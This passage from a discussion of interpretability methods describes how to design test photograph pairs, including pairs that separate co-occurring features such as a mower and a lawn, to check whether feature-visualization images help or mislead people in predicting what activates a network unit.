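The choice of test photographs would matter as much as the choice of reference images. The unit's measured activations would determine the right answer for each pair of photographs. Some pairs should be ordinary photographs, to test whether the visualizations help people predict typical responses. Other pairs should separate things that usually occur together, for example by showing a mower on concrete in one photograph and a lawn without a mower in the other. If people who had seen a generator's images did worse on these separated pairs than people who had seen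 no images, the images would have misled them about what activates the unit.
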